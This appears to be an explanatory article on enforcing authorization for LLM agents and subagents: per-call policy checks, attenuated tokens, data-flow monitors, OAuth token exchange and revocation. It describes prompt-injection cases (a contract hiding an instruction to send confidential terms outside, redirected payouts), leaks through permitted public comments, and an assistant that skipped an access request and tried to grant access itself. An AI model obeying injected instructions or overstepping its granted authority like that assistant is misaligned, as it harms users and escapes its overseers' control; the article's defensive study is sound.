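*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* sets out what a service would need to know to judge such a request. Two identical calls to delete a file can differ in who authorised them and what task they serve, so the service would need more than the text of the call. It would have to determine which input led the agent to make the call, where that input came from and what goal the agent was pursuing. The framework treats these determinations as ideal functions because the information isn't recorded anywhere and has to be inferred from the workings of a neural network.

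### Access to a tool and permission for a call

A more modest check compares the details of a call with rules written in advance. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes this from the more common practice of deciding which tools an agent has. It calls that practice "capability gating", although the tools are not capabilities in Hardy's sense. Giving a support agent a refund tool allows it to issue refunds, but doesn't determine whether it may refund $900 to a particular account today.

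Mellafe Zuvic audited specific versions of three published codebases that developers use to build agents: LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, which are general frameworks, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment service. In each, Mellafe Zuvic looked for a check that runs between the model's tool call and its execution, compares the call's actual values with a policy, and refuses the call if anything goes wrong.

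All three control which tools an agent has, but none includes such a check by default:

| Software | What it checks by default | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain/LangGraph | the tool exists, and usually the input has the right form | whether the values are acceptable |
| LlamaIndex | the tool exists | whether the values are acceptable, and any human approval |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | the action is on a list and within the rights of the Stripe key | whether this amount, customer or payment is acceptable |

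A check on the form of the input can reject a refund amount that isn't a number, but it will accept an attacker's account number, which has the same form as a customer's. The Stripe key provides protection, because Stripe's servers can refuse actions outside the key's permissions. Within those permissions, though, the toolkit's public code forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplies. Mellafe Zuvic did not examine the private code on Stripe's servers, which may make further checks, and does not claim to have found a vulnerability in any of the three.

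Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, reached a similar conclusion by other methods. They ran a scripted agent in LangGraph, inspected the code of two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the authorization rules of MCP. None of the three frameworks had a built-in way to limit what a manipulated agent could do with its tools. MCP met some of their requirements, because it restricts each token to one server. But it doesn't require an agent to pass on less authority than it has, and it doesn't record the chain of agents behind a request. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product that fills this gap, so the agreement between the two audits is more persuasive than either alone.

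### ScopeGate and its tests

Mellafe Zuvic also built a control called ScopeGate, which sits between the model and its tools. It allows a call only if the call passes every stage:

1. The policy lists the tool.
2. Restricted values, such as the receiving account, are on an approved list.
3. Any amount of money is a valid number between zero and a ceiling.
4. An action with outside effects has an identifier that prevents accidental repeats, if the policy requires one.
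5. Anything that fails a stage or causes an error is refused.

No model takes part in the decision, and the policy must come from data that no model can change. If the agent could add accounts to the approved list, an injected instruction could make it add the attacker's account and then pay it.

In one test, LangChain's normal code carried out a fixed tool call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account on a simulated payment system. ScopeGate refused the same call. It also refused all 48 unauthorised calls in a prepared set, which included misspelled tool names and unusual numbers. An AI attacker that learned the reason for each refusal made 40 attempts to get around ScopeGate. Of these, 29 were unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate refused them all. It refused none of 10 harmless calls.

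The prepared set had exposed a mistake in an earlier version of ScopeGate, which checked whether the payment amount was above the ceiling. Any greater-than or less-than comparison with the special value "not a number" (NaN) is false, so when the amount was NaN, the check returned false and ScopeGate allowed the payment. ScopeGate now requires the amount to be a finite number within the range.

These results come from one independent researcher who wrote both the control and most of the tests, and the payments were simulated. Ten harmless calls are too few to show that ScopeGate rarely blocks harmless calls. Even if they were a random sample of normal use, zero errors in ten would be compatible with a true error rate of about 25 per cent. Mellafe Zuvic describes the results as limited to the attacks and the number of attempts tested.

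ScopeGate can't detect a harmful call if all its values are acceptable. A manipulated agent could refund a real customer who wasn't owed anything, as long as the account was approved and the amount was below the ceiling. The published algorithm also compares each amount with the ceiling separately, so it would need a running total, like the one in Strands Box, to limit the sum of many small payments.

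The paper's figures on the models themselves show more clearly why some control is needed. In a companion test, injected instructions that appeared to be part of the user's task led 12 cheaper models to attempt unauthorised calls 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 19 per cent for 15 flagship models. Individual models varied widely around these averages, and several of the cheaper ones are now old. But developers often delegate work to save money, so a subagent may well run on a cheaper model than its orchestrator.

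### A token that shrinks along the chain

ScopeGate uses one policy for every call in a conversation. An orchestrator could instead give each subagent a token that allows only what its part of the task requires. Passing on only part of one's authority is called attenuation. The token works much like one of Hardy's capabilities, because the subagent can use only the authority that came with the request.

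Suppose the user does want some invoices paid. The orchestrator starts a finance subagent, which starts another subagent to check the invoices:

| | Orchestrator | Finance subagent | Checking subagent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | October invoices | pay October invoices | check October invoices |
| Allowed actions | read invoices, pay approved suppliers | read invoices, pay approved suppliers | read invoices |
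| Total spending limit | $1,000 | $200 | $0 |
| Expiry | 18:00 | 14:30 | 14:15 |
| Right to pass on | two more levels | one more level | none |

For each new token, the system that issues or checks it must verify that

- actions(child) ⊆ actions(parent)
- limit(child) ≤ limit(parent)
- expiry(child) ≤ expiry(parent)
- levels(child) < levels(parent)

At 14:00, the finance subagent can pay an approved supplier $150. It can't pay $450, even though the orchestrator could, and it can't create a subagent with a $300 limit. If an attacker takes control of the finance subagent through an email, they can cause at most $200 in payments, all to approved suppliers and before 14:30. Unlike the intersection rule on Android, attenuation doesn't reduce the subagent's authority for other tasks, because the limits are attached to the token.

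The spending limit needs more care than the other fields. Five subagents that may each read the invoices can together read only the invoices. But if the orchestrator gives each of five subagents a $1,000 limit, every token passes the comparison with its parent, and together the subagents can spend $5,000. The service must keep a shared total for the whole task, or the orchestrator's limit must cover all its subagents' limits together:

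limit₁ + limit₂ + … + limitₙ ≤ limit(parent)

Some tokens let each holder add limits without contacting the service. One such design, called macaroons, uses a chain of signatures. The service has a secret key k and a one-way function F, whose output doesn't reveal its inputs:

s₀ = F(k, original token)
s₁ = F(s₀, first added limit)
s₂ = F(s₁, second added limit)

An agent that receives the token, its limits and s₂ can add another limit by calculating s₃. It can't remove the second limit, because that would require s₁, which it can't work out from s₂. The service knows k, so it can recalculate the whole chain and check the result.

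Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker that issues a new token at each step and ties it to the agent that receives it, so that a stolen token doesn't work for anyone else. They simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised subagent could perform an average of 1.5 actions with the broker, and all 8,100 when the orchestrator passed on its own unrestricted token. The size of that difference depends on the simulation's setup. The more useful result is that, with the broker, adding services doesn't increase the number of actions a compromised subagent can perform. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that a stolen token still works if the thief can also impersonate the agent it belongs to.

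Attenuation also depends on whether the service can check the limits. A bank can check a payment's amount, account and time, but it probably can't check that the payment is for "October invoices" unless it has the invoices too.

### DelegateGuard and leaks through permitted destinations

The invoice example ends in a payment, but a subagent can also send private data to the wrong place. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) combines attenuation with rules about where data may go. In the paper's example, a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and the orchestrator delegates the formatting to a subagent. The contract contains a hidden instruction for the agent to send the confidential terms to an outside address.

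A component outside the model turns the user's task into an initial grant. Each grant specifies who holds it, its purpose, the kinds of data and operations it covers, the permitted destinations, and how many more times agents may delegate it. The prototype has no expiry. A monitor, also outside the model, allows an action only if all of the following are true:

- the agent holds the grant
- the stated purpose falls within the grant's purpose
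- the grant covers the operation, the kind of data and the destination
- nobody has revoked the grant or any grant above it in the chain

The formatting subagent may send its result only to the user, so the monitor rejects the outside address. It also won't create a grant that adds that address, because the parent grant doesn't include it.

In an initial test, the DelegateGuard monitor allowed 45 harmless actions and blocked 45 violations. Tran-Truong and colleagues treat this as a check that the software follows its rules, because the rules expressly forbid each violation. They then tried the same 45 attacks on two small models. One proposed the attacker's action 42 times and the other 44 times, and the monitor blocked every proposal.

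A longer test let agents exchange messages, learn why the monitor had refused an action and try again. It covered five kinds of task, with nine attacked runs of each. Without the monitor, data leaked in 38 of the 45 attacked runs. With it, data leaked in nine, and the agents completed all 45 harmless runs. The leaks occurred in all nine attacked code-review runs, where the subagent's job was to post a comment that outsiders could read.

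This pattern follows from the design. The monitor examines who is sending what kind of data where, but not the content itself. Proposition 1 in the paper states that no monitor of this kind can prevent a leak through a destination that is both permitted and visible to outsiders. The proof takes a few steps:

1. Some agent may post a comment to a public page under its grant.
2. The monitor's decision depends on the agent, purpose, operation, data label, destination and chain of grants, but not on the comment's text or length.
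3. The monitor therefore makes the same decision for a harmless comment and for one that contains a secret.
4. It must allow the harmless comment, so it allows the secret too.

Stricter monitor rules don't help unless they also block the harmless comment. In 2016, Rajani and colleagues showed a related limit of capabilities, which don't control the value a deputy writes to a permitted location.

The alternative is to check the content of messages. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested a filter that blocked any message containing a secret. Nothing leaked, but the filter also blocked four of five harmless tasks, because those tasks legitimately required sending confidential data to the user or an internal system. The researchers therefore recommend using both methods, with content checks for destinations that outsiders can see. Deciding whether a particular code comment reveals too much remains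 difficult.

A plain list of allowed destinations did as well as DelegateGuard against these leaks. But DelegateGuard blocked ten other transfers that the list permitted. In five, a subagent tried to send data after the user had cancelled the task, and in the other five, it tried to send the wrong kind of data to an allowed destination.

The initial grant matters at least as much as the monitor. When the researchers added one unnecessary outside address to the grant, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, even though the monitor followed its rules. The other 15 failed only because they used revoked grants. Some other mistakes, such as leaving out the right to send data, blocked all the harmless tasks. Someone tired of blocked tasks may be tempted to make the grant too broad.

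### Recording who acts for whom

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes a standard way for one service to obtain a token for calling another while acting for a user. Suppose a user, Alice, has authorised an orchestrator, and its finance subagent needs to use a payment API. The subagent sends the authorization server a subject token, which identifies Alice, and an actor token, which identifies the subagent. The server returns a new token for the payment API.

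The new token can represent this relationship in two ways. With impersonation, it identifies only Alice, so the payment API treats the request as hers. With delegation, it identifies both Alice and the subagent. A field called "act" can also contain earlier agents, one inside another:

Alice, represented by the finance subagent (previously the orchestrator)

After something goes wrong, an investigator can use this record to distinguish Alice's own payments from the subagent's. The API could also use it to set a lower limit for subagents. But the actor token is optional, and the authorization server decides whether to include both identities in the new token.

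The record doesn't prevent the payment in the invoice example. Even if the token correctly identifies the finance subagent as acting for Alice after the orchestrator, the API will still make the payment if the token allows it, because the record doesn't specify what Alice asked for.

The standard allows the new token to have fewer rights than the old one, but a careless request can produce the opposite. If a program requests several rights at several services, it is asking for every combination. Suppose the subagent needs to read from an invoice archive and write to a payment service. If it requests both rights in one token, it asks for

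{read, write} × {archive, payments}

which includes the right to change the archive. The authorization server may refuse, and Jones and colleagues advise programs to limit how much they request. Two separate tokens would avoid the problem.

Several authors have proposed additions to the standard for longer chains of agents. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) objects that the "act" field records who each agent is but not the limits that applied at each step. The authorization server also writes the record alone, without cryptographic confirmation from the agent that delegated the work. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) says the standard doesn't define how to preserve and check the chain through repeated exchanges.

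*Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) proposes that any service should be able to verify, without contacting the authorization server, that each token carries no more authority than the one before it. Services could then reject tokens that had gained rights along the way. Offline checking alone wouldn't solve the problem of the five spending limits, because each service would need to know what the other subagents had spent. All three proposals are early drafts, and none is yet an internet standard.

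### Stopping work that has already spread

If a user notices a suspicious payment and ends the orchestrator's process, the subagents may keep running, just as deleting a container may not stop others it created through Docker. The subagents may run on other computers, hold their own tokens or have left jobs in a queue.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, compare the signs that people might take as proof that a task has stopped:

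| Sign | What it establishes | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| A service acknowledges a cancellation | it accepted or attempted the cancellation | work in progress, subagents and messages already sent |
| The orchestrator's process ends | that process has ended | remote tasks, scheduled jobs and other tokens |
| The authorization server revokes a token | that token is no longer valid under the server's rules | tokens derived from it and requests already accepted |

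A subagent's call to an external API can take effect after the task has ended. Suppose a finance subagent schedules a payment at 13:55 for midnight. At 14:00 the user cancels the task, the orchestrator ends, and the authorization server revokes the token. If the bank checked the token only when it accepted the request at 13:55, it will still make the payment at midnight.

Token exchange has a related gap, since revoking the old token doesn't necessarily revoke the new one. Extending the old token isn't expected to extend the new one either. Jones and colleagues leave it to individual systems to pass revocations on. DelegateGuard does this by checking every grant in the chain before each action, but only for actions that go through its monitor.

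A short expiry limits the damage even if nobody sends a stop message, and it suits tasks of predictable length. But Surapani and colleagues note that a token can remain valid after the task has finished, or expire halfway through it. Users who are asked to renew approval too often can also end up approving everything permanently. The token's expiry doesn't prevent the midnight payment unless the bank checks the expiry again before paying.

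Zhu and Wang propose giving each authorisation a version number. When the user cancels a task with version 4, the system moves to version 5 and stops issuing authority under version 4. Each service then installs a "fence", a rule to reject any further action under version 4. The bank would apply this rule at midnight, just before making the payment.

The services must also account for messages between them. One service may report that it has nothing waiting to send and then send a message, while another reports that it has received nothing just before the message arrives. Both reports can be true while work continues. Zhu and Wang's method therefore matches each message sent with one received before it confirms that the old authority has no remaining effect.

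A subagent may also work for two users, Alice and Bob, at once. If Alice cancels, shutting down the subagent would interrupt Bob's task, but letting it continue with Alice's authority would defeat her cancellation. Under the proposal, the subagent may continue only if Bob's authorisation is enough by itself and the system explicitly switches the work to his authorisation.

Zhu and Wang tested this with simulated services. In three runs without a fence, an action scheduled earlier still ran after the cancellation or version change. In the four runs that tested the fence, including one after a restart, the services rejected the action. The method can't reverse a payment that the bank has already made, and every service involved must support it. If a service provides no way to check or block its remaining work, the result stays "indeterminate" however long one waits.

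This cooperation is easiest to get within one organisation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes systems in which one organisation controls every agent from those that several organisations share. In a shared system, a company can stop its own orchestrator and subagents, but it may only be able to ask a supplier to stop the supplier's agent.

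### What the API can enforce

An orchestrator can give a subagent any instruction in words, but an API can enforce only the limits that it can check:

| Instruction | Can the API enforce it? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices but don't pay them | yes | a token without the right to pay |
| Pay only approved suppliers | yes | a list that no agent can change |
| Spend at most $200 | yes | a running total for the whole task |
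| Stop at 14:30 | yes | expiry, with another check before any scheduled action |
| Don't let other agents use the token | partly | a token tied to one agent |
| Use the invoices only for the summary | no | the subagent's compliance |
| Ignore instructions in the invoices | no | the subagent's compliance |

Tying a token to one agent prevents other agents from presenting it. But a finance subagent can still accept a payment request from another agent and make the payment with its own token. The subagent then becomes a deputy, and the API receives a valid request from the agent the token is tied to.

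Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in where to put a check. A check closer to the service is harder to avoid and has more power to block an action than one closer to the model, but it has less information about the task. They recommend several layers of defense and include training models to resist injected instructions as one of them, because it reduces the number of bad requests that reach the other layers. Training can't guarantee that the model will refuse a particular request.

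Checks at the service also work only where someone has set them up. An attenuated token gives no protection at a server that accepts requests without a token. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 MCP servers on the internet, which found that more than 40 per cent offered tools without any authentication. The researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in how each checked identity.

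Enforcement at the service doesn't depend on why an agent made a bad request, which helps because prompt injection isn't the only cause. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product leader Vivek Vuppala describes a test of an assistant that was supposed to submit requests for access to company systems. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. Although no attacker was involved, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself.

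Vuppala's solution gives the assistant a connection that can only check access. A separate service can change access, but it acts only on an approval recorded in the company's system. It takes the account and access level from that record, not from anything the assistant supplies. If the assistant tries to grant access directly, the application rejects the request, whether a deadline, a misleading document or the assistant's own reasoning led to it.
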